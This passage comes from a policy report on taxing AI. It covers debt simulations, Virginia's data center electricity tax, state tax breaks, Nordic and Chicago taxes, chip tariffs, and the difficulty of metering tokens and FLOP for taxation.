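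Debt falls most, by 49 points, in the last scenario, which combines a shift in income from labor to capital with twice the extra productivity growth. Gordon and Patel present this as debt falling most when income shifts to capital. If doubling the growth doubled the benefit, shared gains would reduce debt by about 78 points, so the shift to capital seems to make the reduction nearly 30 points smaller. This estimate supports their conclusion better than their own comparison does. Their remedy, taxing these gains at ordinary rates, would lower debt by more than 25 additional points, from about 126 percent of GDP to below today's 101 percent.

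Raising as much with a tax on AI would be difficult. Leaving interest aside, 25 percentage points of GDP over 30 years is about 0.8 percent of GDP a year, or about $260 billion in today's economy. To raise that much with a 3 percent tax, annual AI sales would have to be more than $8 trillion.

Other simulations also find that AI helps the budget, but less if many people lose their jobs. Axios' *What an AI productivity surge would mean for the fiscal outlook* (2026) describes a model from the Budget Lab at Yale in which debt levels off as a share of the economy only with strong productivity growth and no mass unemployment. Third Way's *Democrats Have Options to Meet Fiscal Goals* cites the lab's estimate that by 2035 AI would reduce the annual deficit by 0.8 percent of GDP, after subtracting the cost of helping workers. Bove's *AI’s $2.2 trillion deficit fix is already half fake, economists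 say* (2026) reports that economists at Brookings and the Federal Reserve put the possible saving at $2.2 trillion by 2036, but that disruption from AI could erase more than half of it. The Brookings working paper *Can AI restore fiscal sustainability in the US* also allows for longer lives and higher defense spending, but still finds that GDP growth has by far the largest effect on deficits.

Growth matters so much that a tax that slowed AI could cost the government more than it raised, but a rate as low as 3 percent probably wouldn't unless it slowed the development of better models. Suppose AI sales reach 3 percent of GDP, about ten times what OpenAI and Anthropic earn now. A 3 percent tax on them would raise 0.09 percent of GDP a year, or about 2.7 percent of GDP over 30 years. If the tax also reduced AI's boost to productivity by 3 percent, the government would lose about 3 percent of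 the 39-point improvement, or 1.2 points. The government would lose money overall only if the tax reduced the boost by more than about 7 percent.

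## Taxes already levied on data centers, chips and automation

The demand studies compare prices on one marketplace. Evidence of how AI companies respond to an actual tax comes from governments that already charge one or have withdrawn a tax break. These policies weren't designed as experiments, and AI investment was growing quickly almost everywhere, so a building boom after a tax increase doesn't prove that the tax was harmless.

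### Virginia's tax on data center electricity

Virginia is the largest data center market in the world, with 35 percent of the giant "hyperscale" sites, according to National Law Review's *Virginia Adds Electricity Consumption Tax but Stops Short of Repealing Data Center* (2026). The state attracted them partly by exempting their equipment from sales tax, an exemption that state Senate Democrats tried to end in 2026. House Democrats and Governor Abigail Spanberger, also a Democrat, objected that this would be like breaking a contract (Aton, *Virginia Dems clinch deal to tax data centers*, 2026). The dispute held up the budget for months. The Senate then proposed an emissions-based fee that would have raised about $1.7 billion over two years, and the two sides settled on a smaller tax on electricity. The budget passed the Senate 23 to 16 and the House 71 to 22 (Andrews, *Virginia budget with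 data center tax moves to Spanberger's desk*, 2026).

The Virginia General Assembly's *Data Center Electricity Consumption Tax* (2026) charges operators 1.1 cents for every kilowatt-hour a data center uses from July 2026 through June 2028, including electricity the company generates itself. The tax applies to sites with at least one megawatt of capacity, except those that mainly provide internet access or communication services. Greenberg Traurig's *Virginia Legislature Approves Tax on Data Center Electricity Consumption* (2026) infers from this exemption that AI is the main target, but data centers that run ordinary cloud storage and business software are taxed at the same rate.

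If several companies share a building, whoever pays the electricity bill owes the tax. That company may be able to charge its tenants for it, depending on their contracts.

The state keeps at most $600 million a year. It refunds anything above that, minus the cost of running the tax, to the operators in proportion to what they paid. At 1.1 cents per kilowatt-hour, the tax raises $600 million when data centers use about 54.5 billion kilowatt-hours (54.5 terawatt-hours, or TWh) a year. The table shows the effect of different levels of use, ignoring administrative costs, and includes the bill for a 500-megawatt site that runs at full power all year.

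| Taxable use in a year | Tax collected | Refunded | Effective rate per kWh | 500 MW site pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 TWh | $440 million | Nothing | 1.10 cents | $48 million |
| 54.5 TWh | $600 million | Nothing | 1.10 cents | $48 million |
| 70 TWh | $770 million | $170 million | 0.86 cents | $38 million |
| 100 TWh | $1.1 billion | $500 million | 0.60 cents | $26 million |

Above the cap, an operator that uses more electricity pays a larger share of a fixed tax bill, and the other operators pay less. For example, an operator that uses a tenth of a statewide total of 80 TWh pays an average of 0.75 cents per kilowatt-hour. Using one more kilowatt-hour raises its tax by about 0.68 cents but doesn't raise the state's revenue. Each company still has a reason to save power, but the industry as a whole can grow without paying more tax.

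Greenberg Traurig concludes that legislators wanted to balance the budget, not discourage data centers, since states don't refund taxes meant to discourage something, such as cigarette taxes, when people do more of it than expected. Donnellan (2026), in *Virginia's power tax exposes policy trade-offs*, similarly argues that the flat rate gives companies no reason to relieve the grid or cut emissions except by using less electricity, because they pay the same at midnight as at peak demand and the same for solar power as for coal.

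The tax is also small compared with the cost of AI computing. For the 1.4-kilowatt chip in the earlier examples, it comes to about 1.5 cents an hour, which is 0.8 percent of the rent at $2 an hour and 0.4 percent at $4. Even if every data center in the world paid this tax and customers bore all of it, AI use would fall by less than 1 percent at an elasticity of −1.1. Growth would make up that fall in about three days if use triples every year.

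Moving to avoid such a tax would rarely be worthwhile. A 500-megawatt site has room for about 357,000 of these chips, which would earn $6.3 billion a year in rent at $2 per chip per hour. The site's tax for the full two years is about $96 million, less than six days' rent. If moving to another state delayed the opening by a week, the company would lose more in rent than it saved in tax.

The equipment exemption saves operators much more than the electricity tax costs them. If a chip and its share of the server cost $40,000, a 6 percent sales tax would add $2,400, while the electricity tax on that chip comes to $270 over two years. Donnellan finds a similar imbalance statewide. Operators reported $1.94 billion in sales tax savings for fiscal year 2025, more than three times the $600 million the state can keep from the new tax. He cautions that companies calculated the savings themselves, and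 that the total includes local taxes and changes with the pace of construction.

### Receipts and reactions so far

In October the State Corporation Commission, which collects the tax, told state senators that it had brought in only about $26 million for July and August, when it should have brought in about $100 million (Scott, 2026, *New tax on data center power consumption takes effect slowly*).

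Late payments, or accounts that utilities had not yet identified as taxable, are more likely to explain the gap than lower electricity use by data centers. The commission had until late August to issue its guidelines, and the first payments were due in September. Lower use could not explain a gap this large. The $26 million corresponds to 2.4 TWh in two months, or about 14 TWh a year, but the Electric Power Research Institute estimated that Virginia's data centers already used about 34 TWh in 2023. If receipts stayed this low, the tax would raise about $156 million a year, and the refund would never take effect.

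The Data Center Coalition, an industry group, said the tax would "drive away investment and job creation" and that Virginia was "no longer a reliable partner". The coalition had also paid for television and online ads against ending the equipment exemption, according to NOTUS's *‘The Battle Line Has Been Drawn’ Around Virginia’s Data Centers*. Environmental groups were also unhappy with the budget. Victoria Higgins of the Chesapeake Climate Action Network Action Fund told Virginia Business that it offered "more studies instead of solutions" while continuing to subsidize some of the world's richest companies.

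If data center construction in Virginia slows, it will be hard to tell whether the tax is the reason, because the state is raising other costs for data centers at the same time. *Virginia to offload more grid costs onto data centers* (Aton, 2026) reports that in August regulators ordered the utility Dominion Energy to move hundreds of millions of dollars in transmission costs from the public to data centers. From January 2027, large customers must also pay for at least 85 percent of the transmission and distribution capacity they reserve, and 60 percent of the generating capacity, whether they use it or not, according to American Action Forum's *Virginia's New Data Center Electricity Rate Class*. Companies may also be worried about losing the equipment exemption. Some senators have promised to try again in 2027, and a legislative study of the exemption is due on December 15, 2026.

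The money goes into the state's general budget and has helped lower health insurance rates for 200,000 people. Yancey (2026) warns in *Taxes from data center electricity helps lower health insurance rates* that this could give Virginia an incentive to have more data centers built. The $600 million cap weakens that incentive, because the state gets nothing from growth beyond it. But the state would still lose money if the industry shrank, and a legislature that came to depend on the revenue could raise the cap.

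A Republican legislator wants to give the proceeds to residential electricity customers instead, but Senate leaders think his bill is unlikely to pass (Beyer, 2026, *Cornett says he'll introduce a bill to pass proceeds of the state's*). The full $600 million is about $68 a year for each of Virginia's 8.8 million residents.

### Do tax breaks decide where companies build?

The sales tax exemptions are a better test than Virginia's new tax of whether taxes change where companies build data centers, because the exemptions have existed longer and are worth more. At least 38 states have tax incentives for data centers, according to *2026 tax preference review* (Whitaker, van Moorsel and Thomas, 2026), an evaluation by Washington State's legislative auditors. If companies would have built in the same places without the exemptions, they would probably tolerate a modest tax too.

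Virginia's exemption lets qualifying data center operators buy servers, software, cooling equipment and backup generators without paying sales tax until 2035, or as late as 2050 if they invest more and hire more people. To qualify, an operator generally has to invest at least $150 million and create 50 jobs that pay one and a half times the prevailing average wage, according to *Virginia Preserves Data Center Tax Incentive, Adds New Electricity Consumption Tax* (Wingfield, 2026).

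Virginia's legislative auditors, the Joint Legislative Audit and Review Commission, estimated in 2024 that each dollar of tax the state gave up through its data center exemption brought back 48 cents in other state revenue. In November 2026 they put the figure at 22 cents, according to Potomac Local News' *Virginia data center tax break returns 22 cents per $1* (2026). Companies saved an average of $811.5 million a year from fiscal 2021 through 2025, and the business that the exemption attracted generated $179.4 million a year in state taxes.

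The exemption could still be effective at attracting data centers. Even a data center that came only because of the exemption may bring in little state revenue, because it employs few people and the state has chosen not to tax its most expensive purchases. Scott (2026), in *JLARC*, reports that the same auditors found every $1 million in exempted tax produced 29 jobs and added $6 million to the state's economy. Cardinal News' *A state study found that data center tax break was Virginia’s 2nd* (2026) reports that in an earlier comparison with Virginia's other incentives, only grants produced more jobs per $1 million.

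Companies using Washington's exemption for data centers in urban counties saved an estimated $42.4 million from 2023 to 2026 and reported adding 53 jobs that pay a family wage, or $800,000 in savings per job. Washington's figures look much worse than Virginia's, but the two aren't comparable because Washington's job count excludes the nearly 300 temporary construction jobs that the companies also reported.

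All these results depend on how much companies would have built without a tax break, which nobody can observe. In 2019 Virginia's auditors estimated that 90 percent of the investment by companies receiving the exemption would not have happened in the state without it. But a University of Georgia study of Georgia's exemption estimated that 70 percent of data center construction would have happened anyway, according to The Augusta Press' *State report says data centers a boon to economy despite tax giveaway*. The study still found that data centers helped the state's economy, with 28,350 construction-related jobs and 5,471 jobs running the sites in 2025. But Georgia could have had most of that benefit without the exemption and collected most of the half billion dollars it gave up.

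The difference greatly affects how much revenue a state gives up for each dollar of investment it attracts. Suppose companies buy $100 million of equipment and the state forgoes $6 million in sales tax. If 30 percent of the purchases depended on the exemption, the state gave up 20 cents for each dollar of investment it attracted; if 90 percent did, it gave up less than 7 cents.

Local governments can gain revenue even when the state loses it, and the auditors' figure of 22 cents leaves out local taxes. *Virginia pushes back on data centers* (Sowers, 2026) reports that Loudoun County alone expects $1.3 billion in tax revenue from data centers this year. State officials expect the exemption to cost the same amount in fiscal 2027. If 90 percent of Loudoun's data centers came because of the exemption, the county's revenue from them would nearly cover that cost, but if 30 percent did, it would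 cover less than a third.

Georgia's estimate weakens the case for the exemption but still implies that a tax could move a lot of construction. If the exempted sales tax was 7 percent and removing it raised construction from 70 projects to 100, then each 1 percent change in equipment costs changed construction by around 5 percent. Virginia's electricity tax adds about 0.7 percent to the cost of a $40,000 chip over two years, so it might reduce new construction there by 3 or 4 percent. If the tax became permanent and the chip ran for five years, the reduction would be 8 or 9 percent. Virginia's own 90 percent estimate implies a much stronger response, in which even the two-year tax would cut construction by nearly a quarter. A drop that large should be visible by 2028, though the other cost increases would complicate the comparison.

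The clearest case of a company moving computing because of a tax is from 2009, when Microsoft announced that it would take its new cloud service, Azure, out of its data center in Quincy, Washington, before the commercial launch. It cited a change in local tax law. The state had decided that data centers didn't qualify for a sales tax exemption meant for manufacturers. Washington created an exemption for rural data centers the next year, and Microsoft expanded in Quincy again. Microsoft could move its customers' computing to another state over the internet without moving the building. A tax on data centers could therefore lose part of its base before anyone built a new site elsewhere, if other existing sites had room.

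In 2026 companies have fewer alternatives when a state taxes data centers. Aton reports that the industry used to protect its tax breaks in Virginia by threatening to leave, but that the threat has weakened as other states consider restrictions or even moratoriums on data centers. Greenberg Traurig reports that Maine has repealed its exemption and that Ohio, Illinois and Arizona have suspended theirs. These changes are too recent to show much about whether companies relocate in response. If many states act at once, the effect of each state's change will also be harder to measure, because fewer states without such taxes will remain for comparison.

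In 2025, Good Jobs First, a group that campaigns against corporate subsidies, counted at least ten states that were each losing more than $100 million a year to data center exemptions. To show how quickly the cost can grow, it points to Texas, which raised its forecast for a single year from $130 million to $1 billion within two years. These figures don't establish how many data centers would have come without the exemptions, but they do show the risk of an exemption with no limit. Virginia has not capped its exemption, although it has capped the tax that data centers pay.

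### The Nordic countries

Sweden, Norway and Finland attracted data centers with cold weather, cheap hydropower or nuclear power, and a very low electricity tax rate otherwise mainly for heavy industry. Donnellan reports that Sweden and Norway have since ended the low rate for data centers and that Finland planned to do so in July 2026.

In July 2023, Sweden raised its electricity tax on data centers from 0.6 öre per kilowatt-hour to about 39 öre. The increase was roughly 3.6 US cents, more than three times Virginia's tax. It adds about 5 cents an hour to the cost of running a 1.4-kilowatt chip, or 2.5 percent of a $2 hourly rent. Large investments continued. In June 2024, Microsoft announced that it would spend $3.2 billion on cloud and AI infrastructure in Sweden over two years, and a year later the investment firm Brookfield announced plans to invest up to $10 billion over a longer period.

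The announcements are evidence that a tax of this size doesn't stop AI companies from building, but companies might have invested more under the old rate. They also had other reasons to build there, since Microsoft already had Swedish data centers to expand, demand for AI was rising everywhere, and Swedish electricity was still cheap by European standards.

Cryptocurrency miners are much easier to drive away than AI companies. Norway's government cited the growth of mining as one reason for its decision to end its reduced rate. If a miner pays 5 cents per kilowatt-hour for electricity and that makes up 70 percent of its costs, a tax of 3.6 cents per kilowatt-hour raises its total costs by half. The same tax raises the cost of an AI chip by a few percent. A country could therefore lose most of its miners and keep nearly all its AI computing, so the miners' response wouldn't reliably predict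 what AI companies would do.

### Moving abroad

ITIF and Restrepo warn that taxing compute would push investment out of the United States. The taxes governments have tried so far provide little evidence of this, but their rates are very low. A 10 percent tax on compute would come to 20 cents an hour on a chip that rents for $2 an hour, about 13 times as much as Virginia's tax. At that rate, a 500-megawatt site would owe $626 million a year.

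Over five years, the tax would total 22 percent of the price of a $40,000 chip. The Georgia estimate would imply a loss of about two thirds of new construction if moving to another country were as easy as moving between states, but moving abroad is harder. Companies need licenses to export advanced American chips to many countries, and they have to find electricity, builders and a government they trust. Training is probably easier to move than inference because it doesn't have to be near users. That is a problem for a tax meant to slow the most dangerous training runs, since the formula for leakage reduces the tax's benefit by the share that moves.

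OpenAI and its partners announced a one-gigawatt data center in the United Arab Emirates in 2025, when the United States had no compute tax. If Congress passed one and more companies then built in the Gulf, some of that construction would have happened anyway, so it would not by itself show that the tax had driven companies abroad.

### Tariffs and fees on AI chips

The US government first tried taxing AI chips on sales to China. In August 2025, Nvidia and AMD agreed to give it 15 percent of their revenue from certain AI chips sold there in return for export licenses. The agreement covered Nvidia's H20, a chip designed to meet earlier export limits. Nvidia sold only about $50 million worth of H20s in the quarter that ended in October, so even if it had paid the full 15 percent, the government would have received about $7.5 million.

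The fee probably wasn't the main reason for the weak sales. Chinese officials had discouraged companies from buying the chip, partly over security concerns and partly to help Chinese chipmakers. The episode is therefore little help in estimating how buyers respond to price, but it shows that another government can shrink the base of an export fee by telling its companies not to buy.

In December 2025 President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell a more powerful chip, the H200, to approved Chinese customers if the US government received 25 percent. The Constitution forbids taxes on exports, so a January 2026 proclamation instead put a 25 percent tariff on a narrow group of advanced chips entering the United States. The chips are made in Taiwan, and the tariff applies if they pass through the United States on their way to China.

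The proclamation exempts chips for American data centers. Without that exemption, the tariff would resemble a substantial compute tax. On a $40,000 chip it would come to $10,000, or about 11 percent of five years' rent at $2 an hour. It would raise the cost of both training and inference, and customs officials could collect it without knowing what anyone did with the chip. But a company could put its chips in Canada or Malaysia and use them from the United States over the internet, so the tariff would encourage the move abroad that ITIF fears. Ramzanali groups tariffs and export fees together as one of his 34 options, although a tariff makes computing more expensive at home and an export fee makes it more expensive for foreign rivals.

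### Chicago's cloud tax

Chicago taxes cloud computing customers rather than data centers. In 2015, the city announced that it would extend its longstanding tax on leased equipment to cloud computing, on the theory that a customer who uses a provider's computer is leasing it. Many business customers initially paid a reduced rate of 5.25 percent. The city has since raised that rate to 9 percent in 2021, 11 percent in 2025 and 15 percent in 2026.

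The tax appears to cover many AI services, because their users also enter and retrieve information on someone else's computer. It applies to businesses as well as households. At 15 percent, it would raise the price of a $20 monthly subscription to $23. The rate is five times the 3 percent that Amodei suggested and Casar put in his bill for revenue from AI services.

Providers can't avoid the tax by moving their servers, because it depends on where the customer uses the service. A company with staff inside and outside Chicago can divide its bill between them, so it could pay less by moving employees to the suburbs, but few companies would relocate their offices to save 15 percent on software. The city's repeated increases suggest that it could collect the tax and valued the revenue. It is hard to tell from them how much customers cut back, because cloud use was growing rapidly across the country.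 A careful study would have to compare similar companies on either side of the city limits, and people working from home would make that comparison less reliable.

### Digital services taxes and retaliation

Several countries tax the revenue that large internet companies earn from local users. France introduced a 3 percent digital services tax in 2019, and the United Kingdom followed with a 2 percent tax in 2020. Most such taxes apply to online advertising, marketplaces and social media, so they don't cover an ordinary AI subscription. The revenue thresholds are high, so mainly large American companies pay these taxes.

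These taxes offer some of the best evidence on who would pay a tax on AI revenue. Amazon raised its fees for sellers in France by 3 percent in 2019 and its fees in Britain by 2 percent in 2020, matching each country's tax rate. Google added a 2 percent charge to advertisements shown in Britain. Both companies had enough market power to pass on the tax openly, and a leading AI developer might do the same. Sellers and advertisers may have passed part of it on to consumers or cut their own spending, so the announced fees don't show who finally bore the tax.

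The United States has treated digital services taxes as discrimination against its companies. It threatened tariffs of up to 100 percent on French goods such as champagne in 2019, and later announced tariffs on six other countries before suspending them. In June 2025 President Trump broke off trade talks with Canada over its 3 percent tax. Canada dropped the tax two days later, just before the first payments were due, and the talks resumed. Britain reached a trade agreement with the United States while keeping its tax, which brings in about £800 million a year.

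Canada's reversal is strong evidence that threats can work, since little else changed in those two days. But Canada sends most of its exports to the United States and was also negotiating over much larger tariffs. Larger economies, or countries that trade less with the United States, may be able to resist such threats.

In August 2025 Trump threatened to impose new tariffs on countries that tax or regulate American technology companies, and to restrict exports of American chips to them. A country that taxed the revenue of OpenAI or Google's AI services might therefore lose access to chips its own developers need. A general value-added tax carries less of this risk because it applies to domestic and foreign companies at the same rate.

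### South Korea's smaller tax credit

In 2017 South Korea decided to reduce a tax credit that let companies subtract part of what they spent on automation equipment from their tax bill. The change is often called the first "robot tax", although it only reduced a subsidy. From 2018, large companies' credit fell from 3 percent of the cost to 1 percent, while small companies kept theirs at 7 percent. A $100,000 robot would therefore cost a large manufacturer $2,000 more after tax.

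Faivre and Cen cite an empirical study suggesting that the policy might be a cost-effective way to create jobs. This is plausible even if the effect on jobs was small, because cutting a tax credit raises revenue, while hiring subsidies and public jobs programs cost money. But two other changes in 2018 make the effect hard to isolate. In January the minimum wage rose by 16.4 percent, which gave companies a new reason to automate and probably affected small ones most. In July the government began limiting the working week to 52 hours, starting with companies that had at least 300 employees, which could have led large companies to hire more people or buy more machines.

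Comparing large companies with small ones before and after 2018 could misstate the effect of the cut, because the two labor reforms also affected large and small companies differently. If investment in robots fell by 6 percent at large companies and 1 percent at small ones, for example, the smaller credit would seem to explain a drop of 5 percentage points, but the reforms could have caused that difference or hidden a larger effect. The credit was for equipment that companies bought and installed, whereas an employer that replaces its clerks with a chatbot buys tokens or a subscription and can start or stop within a month. Its response to a tax could therefore be quite different from a factory's.

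## Whether tokens and computation can be metered and taxed

None of the taxes in force requires anyone to measure AI. Virginia taxes electricity that utilities already meter, customs officers count imported chips, and Chicago taxes the amount on a cloud customer's bill. A tax on FLOP or tokens would need a new kind of record, and the company that owes the tax would often be the only one able to keep it.

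### Electricity, chips and chip-hours

Electricity is the easiest base to measure, but a meter doesn't show what the computers were doing. An operator could install a separate meter for each hall of AI chips, but the same chips can also forecast weather or render films. Faivre and Cen ask whether electricity for search results should count as AI use, since those results indirectly produce training data. To avoid such questions, they suggest that the government could tax everything a company does in data centers if it advertises an AI product. That would discourage companies from exaggerating their use of AI, but a bank that advertised a chatbot might also owe AI tax on the servers that process its card payments.

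Auditors could enforce a tax on AI chips by checking each buyer's invoices against the seller's, since a few companies design nearly all the advanced ones. The count of chips would be exact, but owners would pay as much tax on an idle chip as on a busy one. The government would also have to define an AI chip, and companies could design chips that fall outside the definition, much as Nvidia designed the H20 to meet export limits.

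Cloud providers time every rental because they charge by the hour. That makes chip-hours a reliable tax base for rented chips, even though a new chip can do several times as much work in an hour as an old one. A developer that owns its chips has logs of their use, but auditors have no customer bills to compare them with.

### Estimating FLOP

Developers usually estimate FLOP from other records. The EU's AI Act has extra rules for models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and EU guidelines let developers estimate the total from either the chips' running time or the model's design. PPC Land reports that the estimate must be accurate to within 30 percent.

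For the frontier model in the data tax example, both methods give 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, one from its parameters and training tokens and the other from 62.5 million chip-hours at 400 trillion useful operations a second. That rate depends on how much time the chips spent waiting for data. If the developer reported a rate of only 300 trillion, the chip-hour estimate would drop to 6.75 × 10²⁵.

That error hardly matters under the AI Act, because the model is far above the threshold either way. But under a tax of $1 per 10¹⁸ FLOP, the same error would save the developer $22.5 million. Compute is even harder to estimate for complicated model designs, and *Training compute thresholds*, a report for the European Commission, discusses the need for standard methods.

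Operations also differ in precision. Many AI chips can do about twice as many operations per second with 8-bit numbers as with more precise 16-bit numbers. If the law counted both as one FLOP, it would penalize developers for using the faster kind. Otherwise, officials would need a conversion rate and would have to know which kind each developer used.

### One sentence, many token counts

Tokens seem simpler because developers already count them for billing, but each developer decides how to divide text into tokens. A tokenizer, the program that does this, gets its vocabulary from a large sample of text. It starts with single bytes and repeatedly merges the most frequent adjacent pair, so common English words become one token while rarer words remain split into several.

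The University of New Mexico's *How LLMs read* (2026) gives token counts for "I would like to buy a train ticket to Tokyo, please" and its translations. The last two columns show the tax on a million copies of the sentence at 50 cents per million tokens, Cuban's upper limit.

| Language | GPT-4 tokens | GPT-5 tokens | Claude Sonnet 4.6 tokens | Tax with GPT-4 | Tax with GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
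| English | 13 | 13 | 13 | $6.50 | $6.50 |
| Mandarin | 15 | 12 | 14 | $7.50 | $6.00 |
| French | 19 | 15 | 20 | $9.50 | $7.50 |
| Russian | 28 | 14 | 27 | $14.00 | $7.00 |
| Arabic | 34 | 19 | 32 | $17.00 | $9.50 |

A tax on each token would depend on how a model's tokenizer splits text. GPT-4's tokenizer splits the French word "voudrais" into three tokens, "v", "oud" and "rais". GPT-5's has a vocabulary twice as large, which would halve the tax on one Russian sentence. An Arabic speaker using Claude would pay about two and a half times as much tax as an English speaker for the same request.

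A per-token tax would fall much more heavily on some languages than on others. *Token-as-a-Utility* (Aun, Liew and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 tokenizers and found that Tamil text takes between 1.47 and 7.65 times as many tokens as the same text in English. For computer code, the highest count was at most 1.21 times the lowest. Since programming makes up half of the classified tokens on OpenRouter, the tax would treat much of that market fairly evenly.

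Token counts for text in the same language can also differ between models from the same developer. Anthropic introduced a new tokenizer with Claude Opus 4.7 and said that the same text could produce up to 1.35 times as many tokens. The Decoder's *First token counts reveal Opus 4.7 costs significantly more than 4.6* reports outside measurements of 1.47 times as many for technical documentation. The price per token stayed the same, so customers paid 12 to 27 percent more except on short prompts, according to Summerville's analysis of OpenRouter data in *Opus 4.7's New Tokenizer*. Willison reports that Claude Sonnet 5 needs about 30 percent more tokens than its predecessor.

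A per-token tax would have risen with those counts. Anthropic says the Opus tokenizer improves how the model processes text, so the tax would have penalized an improvement. It would also push developers toward longer tokens, whether or not those made the model better.

### Equal tokens, unequal work

Even with one tokenizer and one model, the cost of producing a token varies. A chip has to fetch the model's parameters from memory to write each token, but one fetch can serve all the requests it is handling at the time. Aun and colleagues calculate that on one chip, an output token costs 22.5 times as much when the chip serves a single request as when it serves 70 at once.

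No meter can always bill correctly for chip time if each request's charge doesn't depend on other customers' traffic and the total bill is the sum of those charges. Suppose a chip handles 32 identical requests together, and later handles the same 32 one at a time. The second job takes much more chip time, but the bill is the same for both, so it must be wrong for at least one of them.

One proposal is to measure AI use in a standard unit, defined as the work of generating one token with a small open model under fixed conditions, and to adjust separately for how busy the chips were. In a simulation of five customers, calibrated on real hardware, billing by plain token counts made the most overcharged customer pay 7.36 times as much per unit of chip time as the most undercharged one. The standard unit reduced that ratio to 2.39, and the adjustment reduced it to 1.06. Google and Microsoft have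 their own standard units, but nobody can use them to compare the two companies' bills.

How busy a chip was matters little if the aim is to replace payroll taxes. It would matter to a government that wanted to charge for electricity use, but that government could tax the electricity directly.

Governments can at least collect national totals. According to Aun and colleagues, China's National Data Administration reported more than 140 trillion tokens a day by March 2026, up from about 100 billion in early 2024. Such a total can show rapid growth, but it combines tokens of different sizes, which would be a problem if each company's tax depended on its share of the total.

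### Can auditors trust the count?

Many models now write out long reasoning before they answer. Most major providers charge for this text but show customers only the answer or a summary of the reasoning, according to *Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation* (2025). The paralegal's 500-token summary might come with a bill for 3,500 tokens, and the law firm couldn't check the other 3,000. *Invisible Tokens, Visible Bills* (2025) warns that a provider could charge for reasoning tokens the model never produced, or quietly instruct the model to reason for longer than it needs to.

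Visible text leaves some room for cheating too, because a tokenizer's vocabulary usually offers several ways to split the same word into tokens. A provider could claim that its model wrote "Tokyo" as "Tok" and "yo", and charge for two tokens. *Auditing Pay-Per-Token in Large Language Models* (Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2025) presents a statistical test for this. The auditor compares the reported token count of each answer with the count expected from the model's next-token probabilities. The test caught simulated cheating within about 70 answers while keeping the chance of a false accusation below 5 percent. It works only if the provider shares those probabilities or the model is open.

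Studies of real services give a mixed picture:

- In *AI Observability for Developer Productivity Tools* (2026), the token counts for 40 requests to Claude and Gemini matched the providers' billing dashboards exactly. Both figures came from the provider, so this is evidence of consistent bookkeeping but not of a correct count.
- Lin, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways*, tested ten companies that resell access to models. For GPT-4o, eight charged what their own token counts and prices implied, and two overcharged, by 7.6 and 62.8 percent.
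- Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The More It Says, the More You Pay*, found signs at 7 of 15 services that the provider was secretly making answers longer. An accurate token count wouldn't reveal this, because the model really did write the extra words.

These researchers mainly looked for overcharging, whereas a tax authority would worry about companies reporting too few tokens. Companies have less room to undercount visible text, since any text needs some minimum number of tokens from a given vocabulary. A developer that understated the count on its customers' bills would also lose revenue. To underpay tax without losing revenue, it would have to report different numbers to its customers and to the tax authority, or leave out some requests. Auditors already look for that kind of fraud by comparing sellers' invoices with buyers'. They can't do this for a free chatbot or a developer's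 own use, which generate no invoices.

Technical checks on token counts are improving. *Where Did My Tokens Go?* (Du, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype in which every company that handles a request signs a receipt for it, and an auditor matches the receipts to the final bill. Secure hardware, or a mathematical proof that the provider supplies later, can show that the token count is right. The version with signed receipts added 54 to 66 milliseconds per request and hardly slowed the service. But providers have to take part, so a tax authority would need a law requiring them to.

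### Cloud providers as tax collectors

In *Position*, a University of Oxford paper, Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026) make the most detailed proposal for enforcing a token tax. They propose a percentage surcharge on the price of tokens. Like Korinek and Lockwood, they would tax only final consumers. They would also exempt AI companies below some level of revenue. Rates could differ between model families and between languages. The tax could be delayed until AI was already transforming economic growth, to avoid holding back adoption.

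Cloud providers would collect the tax. They already record how much computing each customer uses and whether it is for training or inference. Irwin and colleagues would also require them to record token use, while protecting users' privacy, and to report to the government how much tax is due. Providers would check developers' figures in three stages, moving to the next stage only if the previous one failed.

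Under the proposal by Irwin and colleagues, the tax authority would first compare a developer's reported token counts with the authority's own logs, without access to the model. If that didn't settle whether the counts were accurate, the developer would pay a standard amount based on average token use for that type of model. As a last resort, the developer would have to open its text generation process to independent auditors. Irwin and colleagues want to avoid this where possible because developers would object to revealing trade secrets.

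The standard amount is modeled on Norway's oil tax. Norway taxes oil companies on an official "norm price" instead of the price they report, because a company could otherwise sell oil cheaply to its own foreign subsidiary and hide the profit there. If the norm price is $70 a barrel and the company reports $60, it pays tax on $70.

Norway knows how many barrels of oil there are and has to assume only the price, whereas the price of tokens is usually public and the quantity is uncertain. Suppose the tax authority assumes that a model uses 50,000 tokens per request. A developer whose customers mostly summarize contracts would pay far too much tax. A developer whose customers run coding agents that use 200,000 tokens per request could cut its tax by three quarters by refusing to cooperate.

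Irwin and colleagues admit that nobody has yet solved either the outside checks or the norm rates. For now, a government would therefore have to rely on the inspections they most want to avoid. They ask researchers to work on five tasks:

1. Find reliable ways to check token counts without access to the model. They suggest secure hardware, estimates of hidden reasoning from the question and answer, and watermarks, which are statistical patterns that a developer can build into a model's text. (A watermark in the answer wouldn't by itself show how much hidden reasoning came before it.)
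2. Develop norm rates from data on how people use each model, and decide who should set them and how often.
3. Simulate the tax's effects on the economy, including how much of it customers would bear and how much useful activity it would prevent.
4. Detect companies that run models on their own machines, perhaps with an international registry of advanced chips or monitoring built into the chips.
5. Compare token taxes with other policies, such as a FLOP tax, a sovereign wealth fund or running AI as a public utility.

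They expect the system to be expensive to run, but think the cost would be small compared with the tax revenue that governments could lose to AI. They don't estimate either amount.

Relying on cloud providers to check AI developers' records also creates conflicts of interest. A cloud provider is an independent check only if it is a separate company from the developer. Irwin and colleagues say that the same duties would apply to a company that both develops models and runs the data centers, but a company like Google would then be auditing itself. Cloud providers can also compete with their customers. Google rents computing to Anthropic while selling its own Gemini models, and it could use detailed token records to see how fast Anthropic's business was growing.

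If the tax were a percentage of the token bill and businesses were exempt, there would be few bills to tax. The customers who pay by the token are mostly businesses, while consumers mostly use free chatbots or pay a flat monthly fee. The government would have to tax the subscription instead, which it could do without counting tokens.

### FLOP or tokens?

Irwin and colleagues accept that a FLOP tax may be easier to audit than a token tax. Regulators already use training FLOP as a rough measure of a model's capability, in the EU's AI Act and in President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. A FLOP tax can also cover training, which produces no tokens for sale.

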